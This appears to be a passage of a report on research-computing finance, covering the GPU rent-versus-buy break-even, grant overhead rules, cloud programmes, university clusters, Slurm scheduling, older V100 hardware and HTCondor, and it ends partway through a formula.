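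Owning a GPU costs roughly the same whether the group uses it or not. Over L years, the group pays the purchase price C plus a running cost O each year, or C + O × L in total. There are 8,760 hours in a year. If the group uses the GPU for a fraction u of them, renting the same hours at a price p would cost 8,760 × L × u × p. The two options cost the same when

u = (C + O × L) / (8,760 × L × p)

This fraction is the break-even utilisation. A group that uses its GPU more than this saves money by owning it.

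Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives a July price of $25,000 to $35,000 for an H100 card alone. A $30,000 card and an assumed $10,000 for its share of a server make C $40,000. If electricity, cooling, repairs and some of an administrator's time cost $6,000 a year, and the card lasts five years, owning it costs $70,000. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a late November rental price of $2.95 an hour for an H100. At a round $3, renting one continuously for five years would cost $131,400, so the break-even is 70,000 / 131,400, or 53 per cent. The group would have to use the card for about 90 hours a week for buying to cost no more than renting.

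The result depends heavily on how long the card stays useful. If nobody needs it after a three-year project, the break-even rises to 74 per cent.

Gaming cards can be cheaper to rent than to buy, even when they are in constant use. The RTX 5090s in the previous section's budget cost about $19,300 each over five years. At the rental price of $0.31 an hour in *Puro-2B*, the formula gives a break-even utilisation of 142 per cent, which is impossible.

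### How overhead changes the choice

Renting computing power on a US federal grant costs more than the rental price because universities add overhead to it, whereas large equipment is exempt. Under the current rules, in eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2024), universities charge overhead on a grant's modified total direct costs, which include salaries, supplies and services.

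The overhead exemption also covers "rental costs", but universities usually treat cloud computing as a service. COGR, an association of research universities, explained in 2015 that a cloud company combines all its costs in one service fee, which counts as a direct cost and is subject to overhead. This makes the effective rental price p × (1 + overhead rate). At an overhead rate of 50 per cent, a $3 GPU-hour costs the grant $4.50, and break-even use falls from 53 to 36 per cent, or about 60 hours a week.

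Rental prices vary so much that the choice of company can matter more than overhead. The table uses five 2026 prices for the same H100, including the median advertised price from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and the AWS price from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated).

| Price per H100-hour | Where the price comes from | Break-even without overhead | Break-even with 50% overhead on rent |
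|---|---|---|---|
| $2.20 | Lowest price in July (Spheron) | 73% | 48% |
| $2.95 | Price index in late November (EconoTimes) | 54% | 36% |
| $3.53 | Median advertised price in mid-October (EconoTimes) | 45% | 30% |
| $5.97 | AWS machines reserved in advance, October (IntuitionLabs) | 27% | 18% |
| $12.29 | Highest price in July (Spheron) | 13% | 9% |

Overhead can lead a group to choose the option that costs more overall. Suppose a group would use an H100 40 per cent of the time, or 17,520 hours over five years. Renting those hours at $3 costs $52,560, and owning the card costs $70,000. But with 50 per cent overhead, renting takes $78,840 out of the grant, so buying is cheaper for the group. The extra $26,280 goes to the university, and the group can't spend it on research.

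The 36 per cent break-even holds if the university charges no overhead on the running costs of an owned GPU. It rises to 43 per cent if the grant pays those costs and the university adds 50 per cent overhead, and falls to 20 per cent if the university pays them itself. Some funders cap direct costs and pay overhead on top. The overhead then doesn't reduce the group's research money, so 53 per cent is the better guide.

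### The $10,000 threshold

Under the federal definition, a computer counts as equipment only if it lasts more than a year and costs at least $10,000, or the university's own accounting threshold if that is lower. Cheaper computers count as supplies, on which universities charge overhead. The federal threshold used to be $5,000, according to Bowling Green State University's *Policies and Guidance*.

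Near the threshold, a cheaper machine can cost the grant more. At a university that uses the $10,000 limit and charges 50 per cent overhead, a $9,000 workstation takes $13,500 out of the grant, while a $10,000 one takes $10,000. The price includes any parts the machine needs to do its job, so a workstation and its GPUs count as one item if the group buys them together. The gaming workstations in the previous section would cost about $18,350 each with their cards, well above the limit. A $4,000 card bought later to replace a broken one would normally count as supplies.

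The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, still applies older rules on indirect costs. In April 2026, it announced that the year's budget law required this and that it would not adopt the updated thresholds for now (NIH, 2026). The announcement doesn't include a threshold for equipment, so a biology group with a quote between $5,000 and $10,000 should check with its grants office.

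The rules may change again. In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed a rewrite of the federal grant rules. Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* reports that the rewrite would not change the system for negotiating overhead rates. Congress has blocked the rewrite until 11 December, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has dropped its proposed 15 per cent cap on overhead, as NSF's *Policy Notice* (2026) confirms.

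### Universities that waive the charge

Some universities have stopped charging overhead on cloud computing. The University of Washington's *UW waives indirect cost on cloud services* (2015) explains why. A $100,000 cluster cost a grant $100,000, while the same amount of cloud computing cost $157,000 with overhead. Yet the university had to house, power and cool the cluster, and only had to pay an invoice for the cloud services.

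UC San Diego's *Cloud Services* describes an overhead waiver that began in July 2017 and also covers computing from the university's own supercomputer centre. The university had found that charging overhead could encourage researchers to buy enough equipment for their busiest periods and then use only a fraction of it.

UNC-Chapel Hill also began waiving the overhead charge on cloud computing in January 2023. Its *Change in F&A Recovery on Cloud Computing Costs* (2022) explains that several funders were limiting the charge and other universities were already waiving it. University of Illinois' *Modified Total Direct Costs (MTDC)* lists a waiver for both cloud services and the campus cluster, so that overhead doesn't favour one over the other. Illinois describes the waiver as its own decision, since the federal formula doesn't exclude these costs.

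A group with $15,000 can rent an H100 at $3 an hour for 5,000 hours if its university waives overhead, but for only 3,333 hours if the university charges 50 per cent. Universities have a reason to hesitate over waivers because they lose the income. In 2015, COGR listed the compromise of charging only the part of overhead that pays for administration.

### CloudBank, STRIDES and company credits

Groups at other universities can avoid the charge through CloudBank, which NSF set up in 2019 to help researchers use commercial clouds. CloudBank handles the accounts and payments, and its agreement with NSF waives indirect costs, according to AWS. NSF has since awarded $20 million for an expansion led by UC San Diego.

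CloudBank was open to new requests in 2026. It covers AWS, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud and Microsoft Azure, according to ACCESS (2026), the NSF programme that gives researchers time on shared national machines. Researchers apply through ACCESS or the NAIRR Pilot, a similar national programme for AI research, and ACCESS makes the awards in dollars rather than GPU-hours. A research request needs a cost estimate, details of any supporting grant and a CV of up to three pages, according to Clemson University's *CloudBank*. The cost estimate is probably the hardest part for newcomers, because they must work out the GPU-hours, storage and data transfers before running anything.

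San Diego State University's *CloudBank* lists the CloudBank service as unsuitable for patient records under US health privacy law, which rules it out for many medical groups.

NIH runs a separate scheme, STRIDES, which offers discounts rather than awards. NIH-funded researchers can use it to rent from AWS, Google or Microsoft, according to NIH's *STRIDES FAQs*. AWS and Google sell through resellers. The discounts cover storage, computing and moving data out of the cloud, according to Clemson University's *NIH STRIDES Initiative*, and Microsoft waives the data-transfer fee. Groups can process patient records if they sign the required privacy agreement with the reseller or cloud company.

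The savings on computing can be small. Yale puts the discount on most AWS services at 9 per cent, which would lower the $5.97 in the table to about $5.43 an hour, still far above the $2.95 index price. If the university also charges 50 per cent overhead, computing that normally costs $100 takes about $137 out of the grant. STRIDES is therefore more useful to a group that already has to use one of the big clouds, perhaps because its data are there. When the NIH grant ends, the group has to find another way to pay for storage or move its data. A group that stays on Google Cloud then has to pay full price.

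Cloud companies also give some researchers free credit, as Modal Labs did for the U-Cast weather team. Sochat and Milroy (2025), in *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models*, note that a company giving credit can expect a paying customer later, but a research group may have no say in what its university buys. They also describe an AWS scheme that gives non-profit organisations $5,000 a year but excludes educational institutions. That amount pays for only about 1,700 hours on an H100 at $3 an hour, so credit works best for a project that can finish before the credit runs out.

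### Rental prices in 2025 and 2026

Rental prices fell for much of 2025. AWS cut its H100 prices by about 44 per cent in June, and smaller companies were charging $1.49 to $2.99 an hour late in the year, according to IntuitionLabs. With the costs assumed above, an owned H100 in constant use costs $1.60 an hour, so renting at $1.49 would have been cheaper even for a group that used its GPU constantly.

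The price of renting an H100 GPU on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Many people in the industry had expected prices to keep falling as newer chips arrived. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps customers find GPUs to rent, attributes the rise to demand from AI companies and to higher memory and server prices, which led some cloud operators to delay new machines.

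Prices at the big cloud providers rose too. In 2025, Sochat and Milroy found that an AWS machine with eight H100s cost $31.46 an hour when reserved in advance. By October 2026 it cost $47.76, about 52 per cent more.

These increases reduce how much computing a fixed grant can buy. About $15,000 would have rented one H100 for a year at the October 2025 contract price, but for less than nine months at the March 2026 price. Groups that already owned their GPUs didn't face these increases.

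Contract customers pay for every hour, including idle ones, so the low contract prices don't belong in the break-even formula. At $2.35 an hour, one H100 costs about $20,600 a year. Two years of payments would buy the card and its share of a server, although the group would still have to run it. A contract makes sense for a group that needs a GPU constantly for one year and has no use for it afterwards.

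Longer contracts with the big clouds can be even less flexible. Sochat and Milroy report discounts of up to 72 per cent for commitments of one or three years. AWS customers can't cancel such a contract and can only try to resell it, which is a serious risk for a group whose grant might end early.

### Short deadlines and newer chips

A renter can use many GPUs at once, an advantage the formula leaves out by treating all GPU-hours as equal. At $2.95 an hour, the 24,000 GPU-hours for the largest AION-1 astronomy model would cost about $71,000, almost the same as owning one H100 for five years. The job would take three and a half days on 288 rented GPUs and nearly three years on the single card. A group with a conference deadline or a short gap between experiments may therefore rent even when the formula shows that owning would cost less.

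But the GPUs may not be available. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis asked providers for 64 H100s or H200s and found that half of the providers were sold out. Groups can reserve GPUs in advance, but AWS requires them to book at least 24 hours at a time, so a group that needs three hours has to pay for a full day. Sochat and Milroy estimate that 32 machines with H100s would cost about $26,000 for a day.

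Renting also gives a group access to chips it couldn't afford to buy. EconoTimes gives these prices for late November:

| GPU | Price per hour | Price compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | 1 |
| H200 | $6.88 | 2.3 times |
| B200 | $9.52 | 3.2 times |
| B300 | $10.85 | 3.7 times |

A newer chip saves money only if it speeds up the job by more than the difference in price. At this price, an H200 is poor value for a model that already fits in an H100's memory. The B300 can be much worse value for simulations. In Zand and colleagues' tests, the Quantum ESPRESSO step ran 16 times slower on a B300 than on a B200, so at these prices it would cost about 18 times as much. Renting one of each chip for an hour is a cheap way to compare them before placing a large order.

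### Interruptions, data fees and surprise bills

Cloud companies rent out spare machines, known as spot instances, at a discount but can take them back at any time. Sochat and Milroy report savings of close to 90 per cent. Spot instances work well for AlphaFold predictions and other short, independent jobs, because an interruption affects only the job in progress. They can also work for training models if the program saves its state regularly. A simulation spread over many machines is riskier, since losing one machine can stop the whole run.

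The discount on interruptible machines can disappear in a shortage. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour per B200 chip for interruptible machines on AWS, well above the November index price for the same chip.

Moving data out of the cloud can also be expensive. Sochat and Milroy cite estimates that cloud companies charge between 3.5 and 80 times what the network capacity costs them. If a company charges $90 per terabyte, downloading one 900 GB forecast from the Astra weather model would cost about $80. Downloading the nearly 700 TB from the full standard test would cost about $63,000, far more than the GPUs that produced it. A group can reduce this charge by analyzing its data in the cloud and downloading only the results.

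Cloud bills often arrive too late to stop an expensive mistake. Sochat and Milroy found that users may not see their costs until the next business day or later. In 2025, an AWS machine with eight H100 GPUs cost at least $55 an hour without a reservation. A student who left one running from Friday evening to Monday morning could have spent about $3,300 before seeing any of the charges.

A group can also pay for machines it never uses. When a user asks for a cluster, the company may supply some of the machines and start charging for them while the user waits for the rest. In one of Sochat and Milroy's earlier tests, this cost $4,000, and the missing machines never arrived. Spending alerts help, but some require extra paid services. A small group should set up alerts before its first large job and ask whether a spending limit can be set in advance. The reseller for Google Cloud under STRIDES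 sets up budgets and alerts for its customers.

### Campus machines and the cloud

University computing centres have generally found the cloud more expensive than their own machines. In the first survey on the subject by the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation, which represents US research computing centres, most respondents were experimenting with commercial clouds, but none had found them cheaper than their current methods. The respondents presumably included people who run campus clusters and have an interest in keeping them. A centre's costs also depend on local electricity prices, staffing and how busy its machines are, so the result doesn't apply directly to a laboratory with one server.

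A campus cluster can make buying cheaper than renting because groups share the hardware. Three groups that would each use an H100 for 20 per cent of the time should rent if they act separately, with or without a 50 per cent overhead charge. If they share one card and their jobs don't clash, it is busy for 60 per cent of the time, and buying it is cheaper than renting at $3 an hour, even without the overhead charge.

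## Sharing a campus cluster: Harvard, Virginia and Illinois

Sharing GPUs keeps them in use, but a university still has to find money for the machines, staff, and a room with enough power and cooling. Whoever provides the money usually influences who may use the GPUs. Harvard, the University of Virginia and the University of Illinois all planned or opened new GPU clusters in 2026. Harvard may use its own central funds, Virginia won a government grant for scientific instruments, and Illinois has money from a charity.

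### Harvard's central fund

Harvard's largest AI cluster belongs to the Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2022 with a $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. The cluster has 1,144 GPUs, 808 of them H100s or H200s, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). The institute's affiliates have priority, but Harvard's schools can also sign agreements to use the machines.

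Under the standard rules, each user can use up to 16 GPUs at once, and each account, which several people may share, can use up to 96. A user with 16 H100s would need about two months to train the largest AION-1 astronomy model and more than seven months to train OpenFold3-preview2. With 96 H100s, the AION-1 model would take about ten days and OpenFold3-preview2 about five weeks.

Harvard is now considering a second cluster for the whole university. It would cost about $25 million, half of a new $50 million research fund that the central administration controls. Administrators, not the institute, would choose the GPUs and set the rules. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, told the newspaper that the sum was not final. He expects the new cluster to be about as large as the institute's and to roughly double Harvard's AI computing capacity.

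Getting 1,100 GPUs for Harvard's $25 million looks optimistic. That is less than $23,000 per GPU, while an H100 card alone cost at least $25,000 in July. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Texas A&M was spending $45 million on a system with 760 GPUs of the H100's generation, or about $59,000 per GPU. At that price, Harvard would get about 420. It could get more with a large discount or cheaper chips.

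Harvard says the fund will support servers, cloud computing and access to leading AI models, but it has not published a breakdown. Max Shad, the institute's head of research engineering, said he had not yet seen a plan for implementing the investment, so it is unclear who would pay the engineers. The Zuckerberg and Chan gift does pay for engineers. According to a Yale report, $150 million of the gift is set aside for computing over 15 years, and Sabatini says that sum includes salaries.

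Even if the new cluster is open to all, groups that work with patient records would probably have to stay on Harvard Medical School's separate cluster, which has tighter security for sensitive medical data.

### Virginia's instrument grant

Virginia paid for its GPUs with an NIH grant for scientific equipment. NIH gives these grants for expensive instruments that several laboratories will share, such as electron microscopes and brain scanners, and a cluster can qualify. John Van Horn, a professor of psychology and data science, won $2 million to buy 36 Grace Hopper chips, according to the University of Virginia's *UVA Awarded $2 Million NIH Grant to Advance Brain Research Using AI*. That is about $56,000 for each chip, which combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation.

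The chips were in service by August 2026. NIH-funded researchers from any part of the university can use them for neuroscience. They must first describe their project in an application, which an advisory committee approves or rejects (UVA Research News, *36 Grace Hopper Superchips Coming to UVA to Support Brain Data Research*, 2026). Van Horn expects about 30 heavy users in the first year, so each would have little more than one of the 36 chips if they all worked at once. But the chips are on the university's secure system for data about human subjects, where he estimates they will be about 400 times as fast as the existing equipment.

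NIH accepts applications for computer clusters only if the machines will be used solely for biomedical research, so a climate scientist on the same campus can't use them, even when they are idle. NIH's *High-End Instrumentation (HEI) Grant Program (S10 Clinical Trial Not Allowed)*, the 2024 version of the rules, also requires at least three major users with their own NIH research grants. NIH-funded projects must account for at least 75 per cent of the available time. The scientist who wins the grant can't vote on the advisory committee, and none of the major users can chair it.

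The grant pays for equipment but not for electricity, staff, building work or repairs after the first year's warranty. It also pays no overhead, which the university could otherwise put towards those costs. Applicants have to submit a five-year plan that shows who will cover the costs. If each of Virginia's chips draws a kilowatt, electricity at the average US price would cost about $40,000 a year, excluding cooling. An administrator's salary would be considerably higher.

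In June 2026, NIH merged this programme with two smaller ones and raised the largest award to $5 million, enough for 90 chips at Virginia's price. NIH's *Shared Instrumentation Grant (SIG) Program (S10 Clinical Trial Not Allowed)* now lists supercomputing clusters among its examples of eligible instruments and lowers the minimum share for NIH-funded projects to 65 per cent. The new rules still exclude running costs. The next deadline is 1 July 2027, and grants start in March 2028 at the earliest, so applicants have to guess GPU prices at least eight months ahead.

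### Illinois's $334 million machine

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois will receive $334 million from Schmidt Sciences, a non-profit that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded with his wife, Wendy. That is 167 times Virginia's grant, and enough to rent about 4,000 B200s for a year at the late November price. The money will pay for a machine called Garnet, which NCSA (2026) expects to open in mid-2027.

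Garnet is part of the Schmidt Science Computing Network, a group of machines that Schmidt Sciences supports and research institutions own and run. Johns Hopkins University and the University of Chicago are also contributing computing resources to the network. Researchers around the world will be able to use Garnet, and NCSA will reserve some of the time for its own campus. When NCSA announced the grant, it didn't say how large that share will be, so a group at Illinois can't yet tell how much time to expect. It also didn't say who will choose the outside projects.

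The grant lets NCSA buy and operate the machine, and the network also offers expert support and software. This is much broader than Virginia's grant, although NCSA hasn't said how many years of operation the money covers. Garnet will go into a building that NCSA opened in 2010 for an earlier supercomputer, Blue Waters, which ran for about eight years. If Garnet lasts as long, NCSA will need money for a replacement by about 2035.

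The first GPUs will come from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and the B300. Simulation groups that need double precision will hope for the B200.

### Four ways to finance a cluster

In July 2026, the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC) compared the common ways of paying for a cluster in *Models for Sustainability and Strategic Advancement of Institutional Research Computing and Data*. The table uses four of these models.

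| Model | How it works | Whom it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free central service | The university pays, and users pay little or nothing | New groups and groups with small grants | A cut in the university's budget affects every user |
| Charges to users | Groups pay for what they use, at rates meant to recover the full cost | Groups with large, steady grants | Income varies with grants, and the charges keep some groups out |
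| Subscription | Departments or groups pay a yearly fee for access to a common pool | Groups that use the cluster heavily all year | The centre can't easily predict how much subscribers will use |
| Condo | Groups buy part of the cluster and get priority on it; others use it when it is idle | Groups with money for equipment | Groups that have bought nothing may get little or no time |

Charging for every hour can leave GPUs idle when nobody can afford the fee, and an idle GPU saves the university very little. CASC adds that pressure to recover costs can lead groups to set up their own machines, which leaves the shared cluster with fewer paying users.

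Federal overhead rules also favour the condo model, because they exempt purchases of large equipment but not hourly charges. Roughly 70 per cent of R1 universities (the US universities with the most research activity) have condo schemes, according to Shu and colleagues.

Many universities mix the models. Princeton pays for a basic service and charges no hourly fees, but groups that help to pay for extra machines get higher priority. The University of Florida sells shares in its HiPerGator cluster. The use of one GPU costs $1,200 for five years or $260 for one year. The five-year price is less than three cents per GPU-hour, about a hundredth of the cost of renting an H100. It covers only a small part of the hardware's price, since a single A100 cost about $19,000 in 2024. Florida pays for power, cooling and staff centrally.

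CASC recommends that universities fund a basic computing service the way they fund libraries or electricity, and charge only for extras such as reserved GPUs. The recommendation comes mostly from people who run such services and would benefit from larger budgets. The arrangement is still sensible for small groups, because a student can try an idea before the group has a grant to pay for it.

### The capital cliff and the 15 per cent cap

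A grant often pays for a new cluster at a university that has no regular budget for running or replacing it. CASC calls this the "capital cliff". Virginia has to plan for five years of running costs, but someone will also have to pay to replace the 36 chips, and another NIH grant is not certain.

A cluster of 1,100 B300 GPUs, about the size of the Kempner Institute's, would use about $1.3 million of electricity a year at full load, not counting CPUs or cooling. Building a data centre costs about $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, according to an industry index that CASC cites, so new space for the GPUs alone would cost nearly $14 million. Staff are usually the largest expense. They are also the hardest to cut, because a centre that loses its engineers may not be able to keep the machines running.

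Higher prices have also slowed purchases. Some orders that universities used to treat as ordinary spending now count as capital purchases and need further approval. By the time approval comes, the supplier's quote may have expired.

Many universities pay for part of their computing service with overhead from research grants. Recent proposals would have capped overhead at 15 per cent of direct costs. A university with $200 million of direct costs that carry overhead at 50 per cent collects $100 million. Under the cap, it would collect $30 million. If the computing centre gets 2 per cent of the overhead, the centre's income would fall from $2 million to $600,000. That would pay for about four engineers at $150,000 each, including benefits, and leave nothing for electricity or new machines.

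The university could protect the centre by cutting something else, but laboratories, libraries and safety offices would lose the same proportion of their overhead funding. NSF has dropped its version of the cap, but the proposals have still made planning harder for computing centres, because a GPU bought today needs power and staff for five years or more.

One weakness of paying for GPUs through overhead is that every grant at a given rate contributes the same percentage, whether the project trains large models or never uses the cluster. A group of US higher education and research associations has proposed dividing research costs into three categories, including support for particular projects. Computing could then be listed as a separate cost, and a heavy user's grant might pay more of it.

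Universities can also reduce costs by sharing a building. Harvard, MIT, Yale and several others use the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center in Holyoke, which cost $165 million in state, federal and university money. Each university keeps its own section and lets the others use some of its machines when they are idle. Brown University announced on 3 December that it would join too (*Brown joins collaborative computing center to meet growing data demands, expand research*, 2026). Members don't have to build their own data centres, but they still have to buy their own GPUs.

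### How the queue works

To run a job on a shared cluster, a researcher requests a number of GPUs and a time limit. A program called a scheduler determines which job starts next. Most university clusters use one called Slurm. It gives each waiting job a priority score, which can depend on how long the job has waited, how large it is, whether the group has paid for priority and how much the group has used the cluster recently.

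Recent use enters the score through a rule called fair share. One of Slurm's formulas is

F = 2^(−U / S)

Here S is the group's share of the cluster and U is the proportion of the cluster it has used, with recent use counting most. A group that has used nothing scores 1, one that has used exactly its share scores 0.5, and one that has used three times its share scores 0.125.

In a hypothetical cluster of 64 GPUs, the university bought 16 for everyone and six groups bought eight each. A biology group with no GPUs of its own needs eight for 20 hours, but all 16 common GPUs are busy and a physics group is already waiting for eight of them. Twenty groups have equal shares of the common GPUs, or 5 per cent each. The biologists have recently used 2.5 per cent, so their fair-share score is 0.71. The physicists have used 15 per cent, so theirs is 0.125. If fair share counts for most of the priority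 score, the biologists go first, although the physicists asked earlier. They still have to wait for eight GPUs to become free, which could take a day or more.

The biologists could also try the GPUs that other groups own. Suppose eight of these are idle at ten in the morning, so the job starts at once. At four in the afternoon, the owners submit their own job, and the scheduler stops the biologists' job to make room, which is called preemption. By then the job has used 48 GPU-hours, and the biologists lose all of that work unless the program has been saving its state. If it saves every hour, they lose at most eight GPU-hours and can continue later.

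Jobs with short time limits can often start sooner. When the scheduler is holding GPUs for a large job that will begin at two o'clock, it may let a smaller job use them first, as long as the smaller job's time limit ends before two. This is called backfill. A job that needs three hours could start immediately at ten o'clock, but it has to wait if the group requests 24 hours just to be safe.

On Florida's cluster, each paying group has priority on the GPUs it has paid for. It can also use up to nine times as many additional GPUs when they are idle, though those jobs start with about a fortieth of the normal priority. A group that pays $260 for one GPU for a year could therefore sometimes run jobs on nine more. This is excellent value for short, independent jobs but less useful to a group with a deadline, since the extra GPUs may all be busy that week.

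Some clusters also divide a single GPU among several small jobs, so a job that needs only a few gigabytes of memory doesn't occupy a whole 80 GB card. Shu and colleagues describe a system called MISO that predicts the best way to split each GPU and cuts the average time to finish a job by about half. Large training jobs don't benefit directly, but they may have fewer small jobs ahead of them in the queue.

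There is little good evidence on how long researchers wait for their jobs to start. A 2024 industry survey found a median wait of 1.9 hours for small jobs, those on fewer than 128 processor cores, but that figure doesn't show how long people wait for larger jobs or for GPUs.

### How fast university clusters are growing

Shu and colleagues at the University of Georgia compared clusters at more than 50 leading US research universities with machines at national laboratories and technology companies. They included only systems that could do at least 100 trillion operations a second or had at least 100 GPUs, and left out temporary cloud credits. They drew mainly on published descriptions and rankings such as the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers. The last column of the table shows what their yearly rates would amount to from 2020 to 2025.

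| Type of computer | Growth in capacity per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| University clusters | 18% | 2.3 times |
| National laboratories | 43% | 6 times |
| Technology companies | 78% | 18 times |

These rates are doubtful because the paper doesn't show how they were calculated, and some of its other figures contradict them. As evidence for the 43 per cent, it cites a rise in the speed of the top national laboratory machine from 0.20 to 1.74 exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second). That is growth of 72 per cent a year if the rise took four years, or 54 per cent if it took five. The paper also describes these machines as doubling in speed about every 18 months, which would be 59 per cent a year.

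The company figures are hard to compare with the others because Shu and colleagues support them with speeds for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while the TOP500 test measures double precision. A chip can do many times more low-precision operations a second than double-precision ones. When a company switches to chips designed for machine learning, its computing power can therefore appear to grow very quickly, even if it doesn't run climate simulations much faster.

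The paper is also inconsistent about which machines count as university systems and which as national ones. Its definitions group NSF-funded national centres with the national laboratories, but it then lists Frontera, an NSF-funded machine at the University of Texas, as a leading university system. The choice of category for a machine that large can change a growth rate considerably.

By the paper's estimate, all the campus systems together sustain about 50 petaflops. El Capitan, the fastest national laboratory machine in 2025, reached 1,742 petaflops, about 35 times as much. But much of El Capitan's time goes to nuclear weapons research, so the difference in what university scientists can use is less than 35-fold.

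University machines have not moved much closer to the top since then. Texas A&M's new VISION was the fastest US university supercomputer on the June 2026 list, ranking 66th worldwide (The Gilmer Mirror, *Texas A&M System Home to Nation's Fastest University Supercomputer*, 2026). The best university position a year earlier was 68th, according to the survey.

World rankings are also a poor guide for a laboratory that needs eight GPUs for a week, because the length of its own university's queue matters more. The survey excludes clusters below its size limits, so it provides no evidence about universities with only a few dozen GPUs.

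### Dependence on donors

The donors behind the Harvard and Illinois machines can provide far more than a normal equipment grant, but they choose which universities and fields to support. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation, has a cluster of 1,024 GPUs for non-profit research in the life sciences. Researchers at US universities can apply to use it for models that simulate cells, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. Successful applicants get computing time instead of money, and the smallest request is for 96 GPUs, the most a single account can normally use on the Kempner Institute's cluster. A biologist who needs four GPUs would do better with a campus cluster or a small award from the National AI Research Resource.

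The Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and basic science, gives similar support to physics and astronomy. It runs the Flatiron Institute, which provided some of the computing for OpenFold, and supports Polymathic AI, the collaboration that built the AION-1 astronomy models. Groups that work with these organisations can train models that few universities could pay for, while a group in a field without such a donor has to compete for ordinary grants.

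Donors can also influence how universities buy and run GPUs. Schmidt Sciences (2026) encourages its grantees to consider carbon-free energy, water use and suppliers' human rights records when they buy GPUs or cloud services. Grantees don't have to follow this advice, but a university that hopes for another grant has a reason to.

A large gift can leave a university with costs it would not otherwise have taken on. The computing part of the Kempner Institute's gift averages $10 million a year. If the 15 years of payments began when the institute opened, they will end in about 2037. By then the institute will probably have replaced most of its GPUs at least twice, and Harvard will have to find other money for the next set and for the engineers.

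## Reusing: old GPUs, idle machines and volunteers' computers

GPUs usually still work when a university replaces them, and newer ones often stand idle between projects. Small groups can get time on both for little or no money. A few also run simulations on volunteers' home computers. This hardware tends to take more of a group's time than a new GPU would, because current software may not support it or its owner can take it back at any moment.

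### The old V100s on Bede

Several universities in northern England share Bede, a GPU cluster at Durham University. N8 CIR, their joint centre for research computing, lists 32 machines with four V100s each and eight newer machines with Grace Hopper chips, the type that Virginia bought. According to the University of Sheffield, one of the eight holds two chips, so Bede has nine new GPUs and 128 old ones.

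In August 2026, the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* reported that demand for Bede's Grace Hopper machines exceeded their capacity, while its V100s had capacity to spare. Yet the V100s still provide about three quarters of Bede's double-precision capacity, based on the chips' rated speeds.

Bede nearly closed that summer. The universities had already paid for one extension, and N8 CIR's *Bede service to be extended until March 2026* calls the future of national funding for such machines uncertain. When the money ran out in July, six of the eight universities (Durham, Lancaster, Leeds, Liverpool, Manchester and York) agreed to pay for another year. Researchers elsewhere, including those at Sheffield, had to remove their data by 31 July. Each of the six now gets a sixth of the time, about 187,000 V100-hours a year, instead of an eighth. That is a lot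 of computing, but a PhD student starting now can't count on having it for a whole thesis.

The V100 is still good at double precision, with a rated speed of about 7.8 trillion operations a second, six times that of the new B300. Bede's V100s also have a fast link to the CPUs, which helps when a job doesn't fit in GPU memory. Bede's internal network is fast enough for jobs that run on several machines, so a group can test a program there before applying for a national machine such as Isambard-AI. V100s can also run AlphaFold 2 and climate emulators such as ArchesClimate, but AlphaFold 3 needs a GPU from 2020 or later.

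For machine learning on old GPUs, software is a bigger problem than speed. GPU programs depend on CUDA, NVIDIA's software for its chips, and CUDA 13 no longer supports Volta, the V100's generation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to drop CUDA support for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs* quotes NVIDIA's advice to "plan migration to newer architectures". NVIDIA also dropped Volta from new versions of cuDNN, a library of machine-learning routines. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that PyTorch, which many researchers use to build and train models, couldn't move to the new cuDNN while it supported the V100.

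The PyTorch team kept a separate version for older cards until release 2.14. From 2.15 there is no ready-made version for the V100, according to PyTorch's *Notice*, although users can still build one from the source code. vLLM, a program for running language models, no longer officially supports the V100 either. In the forum thread *Support for V100 (sm 70) on vllm 0.20*, a user describes failing to install vLLM with an older CUDA version.

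A group can finish a project on software that already works, but it may have trouble running a model from 2027 that needs a later version of PyTorch. Bede's V100 machines also have IBM processors, which can't run software compiled for ordinary PCs. Programs written for Summit, an earlier US supercomputer with the same design, should work well. Other groups may have to compile their own software, and Manchester offers only limited support.

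### Idle machines and HTCondor

HTCondor, a program from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, sends jobs to idle computers. In the United States, it manages the OSPool, to which universities and research centres lend their unused capacity. The user lists what each job needs, such as memory and a GPU, and HTCondor finds a machine that has it. Each job has to fit on one machine, and larger requests wait longer because fewer machines can meet them, according to ACCESS. Someone with many small jobs can be using thousands of processor cores within hours, according to ACCESS's *Open Science Grid*.

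The researcher has to divide up the work. A biologist who wants to predict the structures of 10,000 proteins could submit 1,000 jobs of ten proteins each. If the owners of 30 machines take them back, HTCondor restarts those 30 jobs elsewhere and the other 970 carry on.

As on a campus cluster, longer jobs need to save their progress, a practice called checkpointing. OSG (2024), the consortium behind the OSPool, recommends that the program save its state to a file at regular intervals and then exit with an agreed code. HTCondor then copies the file off the machine and restarts the program from that point. If the job is interrupted, HTCondor sends it to another machine with the latest file.

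Suppose interruptions come at random, once every m hours on average. A job that needs T hours and has to start again after each interruption takes an average of

m × (e^(T/m) − 1)

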